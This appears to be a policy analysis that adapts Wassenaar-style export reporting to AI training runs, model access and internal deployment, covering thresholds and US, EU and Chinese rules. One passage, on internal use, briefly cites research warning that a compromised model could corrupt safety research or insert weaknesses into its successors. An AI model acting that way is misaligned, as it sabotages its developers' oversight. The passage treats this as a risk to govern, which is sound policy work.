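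Those totals are well out of date. In May 2025 Epoch AI projected about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in a slow scenario and 80 in a fast one. That is probably the best public estimate for the end of 2026. The total above 10²⁵ FLOP must be much higher than 33. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass that threshold within months. In Epoch AI's published data as of July 2026, the largest known run was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

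All of these are outsiders' estimates, and some are very rough. Epoch AI put Claude 3.7 Sonnet between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 1.0 × 10²⁶, so its true figure could be almost anywhere between the two thresholds. The developer would know the number far more precisely, which is a good reason for governments to exchange developers' figures instead of relying on public trackers. A return could also include unannounced models, which the trackers miss.

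The choice of threshold determines which countries have something to report. Four of the 33 models came from Chinese developers, and the largest of those used an estimated 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. With a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, China could accurately have submitted a blank return in mid-2025, but American readers might well have taken it for concealment. With a threshold of 10²⁵, China would have had models to report, but the form would soon have filled up with models that were no longer of much interest.

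### Whether FLOP still indicates capability

A threshold based on FLOP is only useful if models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. On the whole, they still are. When developers kept their figures secret, Epoch AI could estimate a model's training compute from its scores on standard tests. In a trial on models with known figures, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimates are imprecise, but the method would not have worked if scores and compute were unrelated.

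The relationship between computation and capability is unstable. Developers get more capability out of the same computation each year, so Epoch AI calibrated its method only on models about as efficient as the Llama 3 family or more so. It did not use the method for reasoning models, which do much of their computation after training, while answering a user's question.

Transformer reports that xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet testers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspected that xAI lacked other companies' improvements in training methods. If so, computation still matters, but a reader who knows only the FLOP total may misjudge which company is ahead.

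*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls the size of a pre-training run only "sometimes a proxy" for risk, and suggests that international coordination may later have to focus on post-training or on the use of finished models. Adding reinforcement learning to the reported total addresses post-training, but it doesn't capture the capability a finished model gains when its owner lets it use more computation on each answer.

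These objections are weaker for a voluntary return than they would be for a ban. The threshold only has to pick out the models worth telling other governments about, not rank models by danger. Reporting an unimpressive large model wastes one line of the form, but leaving out an unusually capable small one defeats the purpose. Governments could guard against this with a second trigger, under which any developer that had already filed an entry would also report its most capable new model, whatever its FLOP. McKernon and colleagues suggest something similar for their registry, where developers could group models into families and keep full information only on the most capable ones. The drawback is that deciding which model is "most capable" requires judgement, which the definition of a tank mostly avoids.

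### How a threshold ages

For years, the Wassenaar members' control list of dual-use goods covered computers above a certain speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). MTOPS is a rate, unlike the total FLOP of a training run, but it went out of date for similar reasons.

| Date | Limit | Whose limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Until 1998 | 260 MTOPS | United States |
| From 1998 | 2,000 MTOPS | United States |
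| Early 2002 | 28,000 MTOPS | Wassenaar |
| September 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | Wassenaar |
| December 2005 | 0.75 weighted teraflops (new unit) | Wassenaar |
| Before December 2021 | 29 weighted teraflops | Wassenaar |
| December 2021 | 70 weighted teraflops | Wassenaar |

The changes in 2002 were particularly messy. In January the United States announced that exports of computers to countries such as China, India and Russia would need a licence only above 190,000 MTOPS, up from 85,000. The agreed Wassenaar limit was still 28,000. According to GAO, several members accused the United States of acting unilaterally. In March the Bureau of Export Administration (2002), the American licensing agency, was still raising some of its other control levels from 6,500 to 28,000 to match the agreed limit. Wassenaar members raised the agreed limit almost sevenfold in September. GAO also describes long disagreements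 over whether to keep such computers on the list.

Three years later the members abandoned the unit itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that MTOPS were difficult to calculate and did not adequately distinguish the specialised supercomputers that mattered most for national security from ordinary machines built with cheap processors. They also counted operations on short numbers, which cheap chips had become good at for video and sound. This could overstate a machine's scientific performance by as much as a factor of two.

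FLOP totals have a similar weakness. Developers increasingly train models with shorter, less precise numbers because chips process them faster. The total counts an operation on short numbers the same as one on long numbers, although the former does less work. Two runs with equal totals may therefore differ in ways the form does not show.

Officials had looked for a better measure since 1999. The ideas ranged from counting processors to including the speed of a computer's memory and internal connections. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, every alternative either was hard to define or required more confidential data from manufacturers than the existing formula did. Governments face the same choice with an AI return. They could describe a model much better with details of its data and design, but companies guard those details most closely.

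In December 2021 members also raised the limit set in the new unit, from 29 to 70 weighted teraflops, because ordinary business servers had nearly reached the old one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) records that members expected the increase to leave room for "a few years' growth". The United States did not apply the new limit until March 2023.

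AI training would outgrow that margin much faster. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows 4.6-fold each year. At that rate, a margin like the one between 29 and 70 would last about seven months, slightly longer than one six-month reporting period.

States could avoid constantly renegotiating the threshold by tying it to the largest current model. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts between 45 and 148 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 103 and 306 above 10²⁵, with both totals growing faster each year. A relative threshold would capture a much steadier number. About 15 models a year would come within a factor of ten of the largest, and about 7 within a factor of three, though the uncertainty is wide. With the factor-of-ten threshold, there would be seven or eight entries worldwide per six-month reporting period, which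 a small office could easily read.

To set the threshold at a tenth of the largest training run, governments would need to know the size of that run, which is one of the things the return is supposed to tell them. They could use the previous returns instead. If the largest run reported was 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold for the next period would be 5 × 10²⁵. The adjustment would be automatic, so no participant could veto it as Russia has blocked new Wassenaar listings. A state could still raise everyone's threshold by exaggerating its largest run, although it would have to claim a bigger AI programme than it had. A relative threshold also stops covering older models that may still be dangerous, which is acceptable in a return meant to show how far rivals have got but would make it a poor basis for a safety rule.

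### A specimen entry

The table below gives a sample entry for the run in the worked example, again split between France and Sweden. The developer and the dates are invented. Some fields come from Belfield's list of what companies could disclose before training. Others come from McKernon and colleagues' proposed registry, whose entries developers would revisit twice a year, as often as states file Wassenaar reports.

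| Field | Specimen entry | Would it expose trade secrets? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reporting state | France | No |
| Developer | Exemple IA | No, unless the project is secret |
| Run number | FR-2026-2-01 | No |
| Status | Finished (or: under way, abandoned) | Sometimes. An abandoned run may reveal a failure |
| Start and end | March to August 2026 | Somewhat. Rivals may guess the release date |
| Countries where the computation took place | France, Sweden | No. Exact addresses would be a security risk |
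| Total computation | 1 to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Somewhat. Rivals may estimate the cost |
| All stages included? | Yes | No |
| Method of calculation | Developer's logs | No |
| Starting point | New model (or: name of the earlier model) | Only if the developer has hidden its use of another model |
| Trained on another model's outputs? | No | Sometimes |
| Computation by stage | Pre-training 4.8 × 10²⁵, reinforcement learning 6 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
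| Active parameters | 2 × 10¹¹ | Yes, unless already public |
| Training tokens and sources | 4 × 10¹³, with a list of sources | Yes |
| Type and number of chips | 20,000 of a named model | Yes |

The developer's own government should keep the last four fields on file and leave them out of the return. Companies would fight hardest to keep these fields secret, and the fields above them give a foreign ministry most of what it needs. McKernon and colleagues would collect the parameter count, the data, the hardware and a broad description of the model's design, but for a confidential national registry rather than for rival governments.

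Leaving the fields out would not always protect them, because C = 6ND lets a reader calculate any one of compute, parameters and tokens from the other two. If a return gave the pre-training total as 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the company had published the weights, anyone could count the parameters and work out that the model was trained on about 4 × 10¹³ tokens. The specimen therefore gives one total for all stages and rounds it to a range. The reader loses fairly little, since a government that wants to know whether a rival has caught up will rarely care whether the figure was 1.1 or 1.4 × 10²⁶.

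Combining the stages has greater drawbacks, because a foreign analyst could not tell whether most of the computation went into pre-training or reinforcement learning, and so would learn little about what kind of model to expect. The analyst would also have to trust that the developer had counted every stage. In the worked example, a company that left out only the computation used to generate text for the model's own training would have had nothing to report.

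## Treating deployment and model access as exports

AI exports resemble arms deliveries in that something reaches a foreign user, so they look easier to define than training runs. They are still hard to define because suppliers can provide AI to foreigners in several ways, most of which lack a clear item, quantity or destination.

| What the supplier does | Item | Quantity | Destination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
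| Sends weights abroad | A named model | Copies | Country of the data centre |
| Publishes weights for anyone | A named model | Nobody can count it | Everywhere |
| Sells model access over a network | Use of a named model | Accounts, or tokens processed | Where the customer is, or appears to be |
| Rents out computing power | Remote use of chips | Chip-hours | The renter's country, though the chips may be elsewhere |

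Sending weights abroad is closest to an arms delivery, since a developer copies a file to a particular data centre on a particular date. The number of chips available to run the model is a more useful measure than the number of copies, because the chips limit how much work the model can do there, while anyone who holds one copy can make more at almost no cost.

When a developer sells access to a model, only questions and answers cross the border. The billing system counts tokens exactly, but the provider can't tell from the count whether a customer generated a poem or part of a cyberattack. The provider can locate customers only by their billing and network addresses, and customers can disguise both.

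Rented computing power is the easiest export to quantify. If a company rents 5,000 chips for six months, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and runs them at 40% of capacity, it gets about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Deciding who should report the rental is harder. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that supplies Chinese companies with computing power from American chips in Southeast Asian data centres, some of them in Malaysia. The United States, Singapore and Malaysia could each report the same rental, or each leave it to the others. The simplest rule is probably for the supplier's home government, in this case Singapore, to report it, since the supplier has the invoice.

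### Weights as "software" or "technology"

Wassenaar members already control some exports that have no physical form. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022, since updated) defines software as one or more programs, or sequences of computer instructions, "fixed in any tangible medium of expression". It defines technology as the specific information needed to develop, produce or use a product. This can be technical data, such as blueprints and formulae, or technical assistance, such as training and consulting.

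Model weights don't fit neatly into Wassenaar's definition of either "software" or "technology". They are numbers that a program uses, rather than instructions, and they are not obviously information about some other product. The technology definition lists "models" between diagrams and formulae as an example of technical data, but the drafters were probably not thinking of neural networks.

Wassenaar members agree that their laws should allow controls on electronic transfers as well as physical ones. If a government decided that a set of model weights was a listed item, uploading them to a foreign server would therefore count as an export, just as posting a disk abroad would. Selling access to the model is different, because the weights stay on the provider's computers.

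The lists exempt software and technology "in the public domain", meaning that people can pass it on without restriction. Copyright alone does not count as a restriction. The exemption makes sense because requiring a supplier to get an export licence achieves nothing once the buyer can get the same thing elsewhere. Most open-weight models would presumably qualify, though one whose licence limits who can redistribute it might not. The exemption may not cover the act of publishing itself, since the weights are not yet public when the developer decides to release them.

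SIPRI examined how these rules apply to AI in a 2026 analysis by Kolja Brockmann. It concludes that they can cover algorithms, training data and finished models, but only when there is a close enough link to a controlled item or a prohibited use:

- Basic machine-learning algorithms have so many uses that they would mostly escape control. Members control technology only if it is "required", meaning peculiarly responsible for a listed item's controlled performance.
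- Training data is easier to link to a purpose, because developers select and label it with particular capabilities in mind.
- A finished model can count as controlled software if its developer specially designed or modified it for a controlled item. A model built to guide a missile would be a fairly clear case.
- Governments can also stop exports of unlisted software if the buyer intends to use it for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or for military purposes in a country under a UN arms embargo.

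States interpret these tests differently, and Brockmann wants them to publish guidance and add list entries for specific sensitive uses such as facial recognition. He warns that controlling every transfer of widely applicable models would seriously disrupt AI development and trade.

That is a problem for reusing the Wassenaar lists, because frontier models are among the most widely applicable kinds of software. An AI return could avoid it by requiring states to report, in the export half of the form, exports of every model listed in the training half, whatever the buyer wants it for. States can accept such a broad rule because they would only be reporting the exports, not licensing them.

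### The 2013 control on intrusion software

Wassenaar members had already found code hard to define. In 2013 they agreed to control items connected with "intrusion software", which evades a computer's monitoring tools or defeats its protections to take data, change it or run outside instructions. They listed the systems that generate, direct or deliver intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself.

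People who defend computers exchange much of the same knowledge as people who attack them. A researcher who finds a flaw in a phone may write code that exploits it, then explain the code to the manufacturer in another country. Under the original wording, that explanation could have needed an export licence.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) reports that the United States received almost 300 comments when it proposed to adopt the control in May 2015. Many commenters argued that the wording covered far more than members had intended, that licensing would burden legitimate business, and that the control on technology could cripple security research. The government dropped its proposal and went back to the other members in 2016 and 2017 to renegotiate.

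The revised text of December 2017 narrowed the control to tools for the "command and control" of intrusion software. It also exempted ordinary software updates and information that people exchange to report a vulnerability or respond to an attack. The American version took effect in January 2022, more than eight years after members first agreed on the control.

An AI return would not need eight years of legal work, since nobody would have to apply for a licence. But it would face the same kind of difficulty, because the exemption for security researchers depends on why they are sharing the information. A licensing officer can ask them for their reasons, which a table of totals would not include.

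The American officials also had little idea how many exports the new control would affect, because their trade data had no category for the newly listed items. They instead took the value of all American exports of telecommunications, computer and information services in 2019, about $56 billion, and multiplied it by 12.1%, the share of all exports that needed a licence. This was only an estimate for the rule's paperwork, but it shows how little a customs system records about exports of code.

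The Stimson Center's *Reimagining Cyber Arms Control* describes a similar problem with "cyber weapons", many of which are weapons only when used in certain ways. It recommends regulating behaviour and outcomes rather than technologies. For AI, this is an argument for reporting what customers of concern do rather than how much all customers buy.

### What the United States and China control

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule adding model weights to the American control list. It would have required a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, but exempted published weights. In May 2025, shortly before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

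The Commerce Department went much further with two models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 the department told Anthropic it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one in the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. This was the brief suspension that alarmed Europeans. The episode suggests that a "destination" column based on customers' nationality would be unworkable, at least without far stricter identity checks. Customers' billing countries would be easier to report but less accurate.

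The American rules on chips have moved towards covering remote use. Despite the restrictions on selling advanced American chips to China, Chinese companies could still use them over a network (McQue, 2026, *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*). On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to close this loophole. Tang reports that overseas data centres must now identify their end users if they serve companies from countries including China, Russia, Iran and Cuba. The House of Representatives has also passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. The Commerce Department's rule is interim (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*), but if it lasts, a government could fill in the rental entries from suppliers' records.

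China would set the boundary differently. On 16 October 2026, its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The controls would cover the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, or technology that is already public. Consultation closed on 15 November, and no final rules appeared to be public by early December.

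From the day of the proposal, the ministry required exporters to register certain transfers. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that by 22 October the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them for use overseas. Chinese officials therefore have a record of at least some releases of weights, including open ones.

These differences would make the returns hard to compare. If each government copied entries from its own export control files, the American return might include model access while the Chinese one left it out. A reader could easily conclude that Chinese companies had few foreign users, when their government did not count those users' access as an export. The common form would have to define exports independently of national law, and China would then need to collect figures that its proposed controls do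 not require.

Both governments have considered going further. In July 2026, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Chinese officials had discussed such curbs with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The October proposals did not cover online access. Also in July, Quartz (2026) reported that Washington was exploring limits on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reported that, by mid-October, Washington had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List, the main American export blacklist, over allegations of distillation. Limits on using foreign models would restrict imports, which a return modelled on the arms exchange would not show.

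### A specimen access return

Suppose China filed the export half of a return for July to December 2026. The entry below for Kimi K3.1 Pro is real. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, published the model's weights on 4 November, as Sebastian Raschka notes in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The entries for "Model A" are invented.

| Export | Quantity | Destination | What other governments learn |
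| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights of Model A, copied to a data centre run by the developer's subsidiary | One copy, 4,000 chips | Malaysia | Where the copy is, who holds it and roughly how much it can do |
| Weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, published | Unknown | Worldwide | Nothing new |
| Paid access to Model A | 200,000 accounts, 6 × 10¹² tokens | Brazil | Very little |
| Paid access to Model A | 50,000 accounts, 8 × 10¹² tokens | Germany | Very little |
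| Paid access to Model A | 40 accounts, 9 × 10¹² tokens | Indonesia | That a few customers use it extremely heavily |

The Malaysian entry is the most informative, mainly because it names the recipient. The format of Wassenaar's half-yearly figures on approved sales would reduce it to "Model A, one copy, Malaysia", and readers could not tell whether the copy had gone to the developer's own subsidiary or to a foreign army.

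The Kimi entry arrives too late to be useful, because every government interested in the model will already have downloaded it. It also makes any total misleading, because the export that may reach the most people has no quantity to report. States could reasonably leave published models out of the export half of their reports while still reporting the training runs, which may not be public.

The access figures are hard to interpret, though they look precise. The average account uses 3 × 10⁷ tokens in Brazil, 1.6 × 10⁸ in Germany and more than 2 × 10¹¹ in Indonesia, about 7,500 times the Brazilian figure. The Indonesian customers may be resellers whose apps serve millions of people, or they may be collecting answers to train their own model, for which 9 × 10¹² tokens would be plenty. Providers are concerned about this second use, known as distillation. According to CTB with Zhou Zhou, Anthropic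 reported in October 2026 that somebody was attempting to distill its Claude models on an industrial scale.

The Indonesian entry stands out only because Indonesia has so few ordinary customers. If one German company had used 3 × 10¹² tokens, the national total would have hidden it. China could instead list each customer that used more than, say, 10¹² tokens in the period, with its country and whether it was a reseller, a government or something else. The list would be short and far more informative than national totals. But a customer could stay off it by spreading its use over many accounts, and companies would dislike telling foreign governments about their largest clients.

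The premise that officials can define and count the events therefore holds for transfers of weights and for rented computing power. It fails for published weights, but that hardly matters. Officials can count almost everything about model access except what it enables customers to do, which is what they want to know.

### Denial notices for AI customers

A refusal of model access is easier to report than access that was granted, because it has a date, a named customer and a reason, and nobody has to decide how many tokens amount to an export. Reporting refusals also helps other providers. If they learn why a competitor turned a customer away, they can check whether the same customer has just opened an account with them.

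Suppose an American provider closes a company's account because the company's staff kept asking how to make a virus more transmissible. The provider tells its government, which sends the other participants a notice in the format the Wassenaar Arrangement uses for sensitive items. The notice names the customer and gives the reason for the refusal. A French provider could then turn the same company away.

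Wassenaar's 60-day deadline would be far too slow for model access, because a company whose account was closed could sign up elsewhere within minutes. Notices would need to arrive within hours, probably sent directly between providers with copies to governments. The threshold for sending one would also need to be high, because providers close accounts for unpaid bills, spam and many other ordinary reasons, and a government notified of every closure would soon stop reading the notices.

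A company named in a refusal notice could still return under another name or download an open-weight model. Refusals would therefore matter most for capabilities that no open-weight model has yet. A mistaken notice could also shut an innocent customer out of every major provider, so customers would need a way to appeal.

Wassenaar members send refusal notices about buyers in non-member countries. If both the United States and China took part in an AI version, sharing notices would be more awkward politically, because many of the most important refusals would concern each other's companies. An American notice about a Chinese company suspected of distillation would go to the Chinese government, and might mainly serve to warn that the company had been careless. Chinese providers would also learn that the company needed a new supplier.

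Criminals and terrorists are a more promising subject, since neither government wants them to have a powerful model. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May 2026 that talks with China would aim to keep such models from non-state actors, Quartz reported. A denial notice limited to those customers would suit that aim better than any delivery report, because neither government would need to disclose anything about its ordinary sales.

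Close allies could exchange notices about all serious refusals, while a wider group that included rivals could exchange only notices about non-state actors. Reporting a blanket refusal like the one in June 2026 would not help either group, since it does not identify any customer as suspicious.

### Models used only inside the company

A developer can deploy a model without exporting anything. If a company in California trains a model and uses thousands of copies for its own research, no foreign customer receives weights, access or chips, so the United States has nothing to enter in the export half of its report.

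Use by a developer's own staff can look like access from abroad. The company may have researchers in London who use the model over a network, and under the wording of the June 2026 directive, a foreign employee in California would also count. Other governments would learn little from either case, so the form could treat all use by a developer's own staff as internal.

Leaving out internal use altogether would be a serious omission. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) covers models that do "privileged tasks", such as AI research, generating training data and maintaining a developer's core systems. A faulty or compromised model doing this work could corrupt safety research or insert weaknesses into its successors. The paper includes models that are also available to the public, because giving outside customers access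 to a model does not make its internal use safer.

Internal use belongs in the training half of the return, which already covers activity at home. Developers already owe some regulators reports on internal use, but they could owe foreign governments much less. Charnock and colleagues would have developers disclose, among other things:

- which tasks the models do
- how long they work without human direction (seconds, minutes, hours or days)
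- what share of the company's internal computation for running models goes to them
- roughly how many employees have access.

The share of computation would probably tell a rival government the most, because a sharp rise could mean that the developer was automating its research. It is also the riskiest entry to disclose. Charnock and colleagues warn that publishing such a shift could push competitors to speed up their own internal work. They suggest broad summaries for the public and details for regulators or trusted outsiders. Rival governments are neither the public nor trusted outsiders, and they could still react in the same way to a confidential return.

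A cautious version would add two fields to each training entry, one for whether the developer uses the model for its own AI research and one for when that use began. Without them, a company that had shelved its model could have the same entry as a company that was using its model to develop the next one.

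## What governments know about AI developers on their own territory

No major AI power licenses training runs, so officials cannot compile a report from licensing files, as they can for arms. Developers must report to officials on their largest models, but most of these duties begin only when a model goes on sale, and they mostly concern safety rather than the size, dates and location of the training run. The table lists the main duties. It also includes an American duty that has lapsed and the voluntary scheme that partly replaced it.

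| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Content | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US order of 2023 (revoked) | Training or planning a model above 10²⁶ FLOP | Ongoing | Training plans, security, holders of the weights, test results | Department of Commerce | Criminal fine or a year in prison |
| US order of June 2026 | Classified test of cyber capability | Up to 30 days before release to selected partners | Access to the model | Federal agencies | None (voluntary) |
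| California, releases | Releasing a model above 10²⁶ FLOP | On or before release | Uses and restrictions; large developers add risk assessments | The public | $1 million per violation, for large developers |
| California, internal use | Large developer assesses risks of using its own models | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Summary of the assessments | Office of Emergency Services | As above |
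| California, incidents | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Date, description, whether internal use was involved | Office of Emergency Services; for urgent cases, a suitable authority | As above |
| New York (from January 2027) | Largely as in California | 72 hours for incidents | Largely as in California, plus a disclosure statement | Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million |
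| EU AI Act | Model reaches 10²⁵ FLOP, or the developer learns that it will | Two weeks | Evidence that it meets the threshold | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| China's measures of 2023 | Public service that could sway opinion or mobilise people | Before launch, in practice | Security assessment, details of the algorithm | Cyberspace Administration | Suspension, plus fines under other laws |

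### The American duty of 2023

For almost fifteen months, the United States had a reporting requirement that could have supplied most of the information on training for a six-monthly report to other states. Under President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), any company that was training a model above 10²⁶ FLOP, or planned to, had to tell the Department of Commerce about its current and planned training, who held the weights, how it protected them and what its safety tests had found. The threshold was 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies with very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

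The order also directed the department to make American cloud providers report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. Those reports would also have supplied some of the information for the export half.

In September 2024 the department proposed that companies declare each quarter any qualifying run they planned for the next six months, but it never finalised the rule. The Trump administration revoked the order on its first day in office in January 2025 (Mondaq, 2026). This ended the duty just as developers were starting to release models large enough to report. Grok-3, which Epoch AI estimated to be well above the threshold, came out the following month.

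An executive order created the duty quickly because it did not need a vote in Congress, but the next president could also cancel it without one. Other governments would therefore have little reason to rely on an American report with the same legal basis.

### Federal agreements since then

The federal government now relies mainly on agreements with companies. Some of these are with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department unit that tests models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to have their models evaluated before release. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed similar agreements by August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google,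 Microsoft and xAI*.

President Trump added another scheme on 2 June 2026 with an order titled *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, decides whether a model's cyber capabilities are advanced enough to make it a "covered frontier model". Its developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other selected partners. The order specifically does not authorise mandatory licences or clearance for new models.

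Officials with access to a model can learn what it can do, which may matter more than its FLOP total. But the order does not call for developers to disclose that total, or when and where they trained the model. The order's threshold also makes it a poor basis for a report to other states. It would exclude a very large model with mediocre hacking skills, and foreign governments could not tell what the American list left out because the threshold is classified.

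Even Americans know little about how the scheme works. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) describes many details as confidential. The White House finalised the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

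Companies can also decline to take part in voluntary reviews. Hale (2026) reported in *We hope to sign the agreement soon* that in late June the White House was still urging Meta to submit its models for review, as OpenAI, Google and others already did. If the United States relied on a scheme like this for its reports to other governments, it would be volunteering to share information that companies had only volunteered to provide. Information about one company's models could then be missing from the American report without either the government or the companies breaking a promise.

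Meta joined the White House accord of 29 September 2026, whose signatories agreed to work with independent auditors and to stop their models from hacking into other systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The accord originally had no firm deadlines, but in early December six companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of the month and to have independent board committees meet by 31 January 2027, according to The News International's *Trump administration's latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026). None of these commitments requires telling the government about a training run. The auditors might see the relevant records, but they would be working for the companies.

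Eleven AI bills passed committee in Congress over the summer, including one that would require transparency, incident reports and outside audits, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). A Senate draft would let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Unless such a law included its own reporting requirements, it could leave the federal government with less information than it has now.

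### California and New York

The main compulsory duties in the United States come from state law. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, has the full text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

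The developer of such a model must publish a report by the time it releases the model. The report must give the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on them. Large developers, those with annual revenues above $500 million including affiliates, must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. No developer has to publish the dates or location of training, or the FLOP total. Readers also cannot infer from the report that a model passed 10²⁶ FLOP, because companies often publish similar documents for smaller models.

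California's law had a different purpose. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the expert study that preceded it, found that the public lacked information about how developers acquired data, kept models safe and secure, tested them before release and affected people afterwards. Californian voters probably have more use for that information than for a FLOP total, but a foreign ministry trying to judge how far American developers have got would want both.

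The quarterly summaries that large developers send to the Office of Emergency Services are closer to a regular return. They cover catastrophic risks from the developers' own internal use of frontier models. But Charnock and colleagues point out that the law does not specify which facts about internal use a developer should disclose. A developer could describe its risks at length without reporting how much computation it used for any particular model.

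New York's RAISE Act will add to these duties from 1 January 2027. The governor signed the final version in March, which brought key definitions closer to California's (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's alert, 2026). The original bill had also set a training-cost threshold of $100 million (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026). The two states now require identical safety frameworks and public reports (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*), but New York's deadline for reporting incidents is much shorter, at 72 hours (Morrison Foerster, *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*).

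Large developers will also have to file disclosure statements with a new office and pay towards its costs, according to BillTrack50, a legislation tracker. MultiState describes the statements as renewable every two years. The office can write its own rules and may consider further reporting duties. It might therefore be able to ask for FLOP totals and training dates without another statute, although companies could challenge this in court.

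### The European Union

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring developers to report a training run. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets that condition or the developer learns that it will. According to the preamble, developers allocate computing power well in advance, so they can know before training ends that a model will pass the threshold.

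The notice must include the information needed to show that the model meets the condition, which in practice means an estimate of its FLOP. Developers must also keep technical documentation covering the number of parameters, the training data, the computation used, the training time and the energy consumption, and provide it on request. The Commission can therefore obtain most of the information in the specimen entry, including the fields that a return would leave out.

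The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. It can fine a developer for breaking the main rules, and also for ignoring a request for information or answering it misleadingly. If a developer fails to notify the Commission of a model, the Commission can designate the model anyway.

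The duty applies to any developer that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it trained the model. The Commission may therefore hold better records of some American training runs than any American agency does. Those records help the EU understand its suppliers, but the proposed return would have each government report on its own developers, so the Commission could not complete the American return even if it had the figures.

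### China

China regulates services more than models. Under its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm if it offers the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. The main internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, and its provincial offices handle both steps before a large model's public launch. By the end of 2024 they had registered 302 services.

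That total is not comparable to a count of training runs. Registration has no FLOP threshold, so a small chatbot may need to register while a much larger model that serves only businesses or researchers may not. One model can also support several services. The process focuses on whether the training data is legal and whether the service produces forbidden content.

Chinese officials can still find out a good deal, since the measures oblige companies to cooperate with inspections and explain the source, scale and type of their training data and how their algorithms work. The government could probably get a FLOP total from any leading developer by asking. It also has some records for the export half of the return, because the commerce ministry began registering certain transfers of AI technology in October 2026.

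### Following one run through the rules

Exemple IA's hypothetical run shows how much the timing differs. If pre-training started on 1 March and used 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 70 days, the run would pass 10²⁵ FLOP after about 15 days, and the company would have to notify the Commission by the end of March at the latest. The notice would be due earlier because the company had planned a much larger run.

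Now suppose the company was Californian, sold nothing in Europe and released the model in November, and that its total training compute, including reinforcement learning, passed 10²⁶ FLOP in August. California would still receive no notice when the run started, passed the threshold or finished. The public report would appear in November, about eight months after the Commission would have known. A Chinese company could also wait to register the service until it was preparing a public launch.

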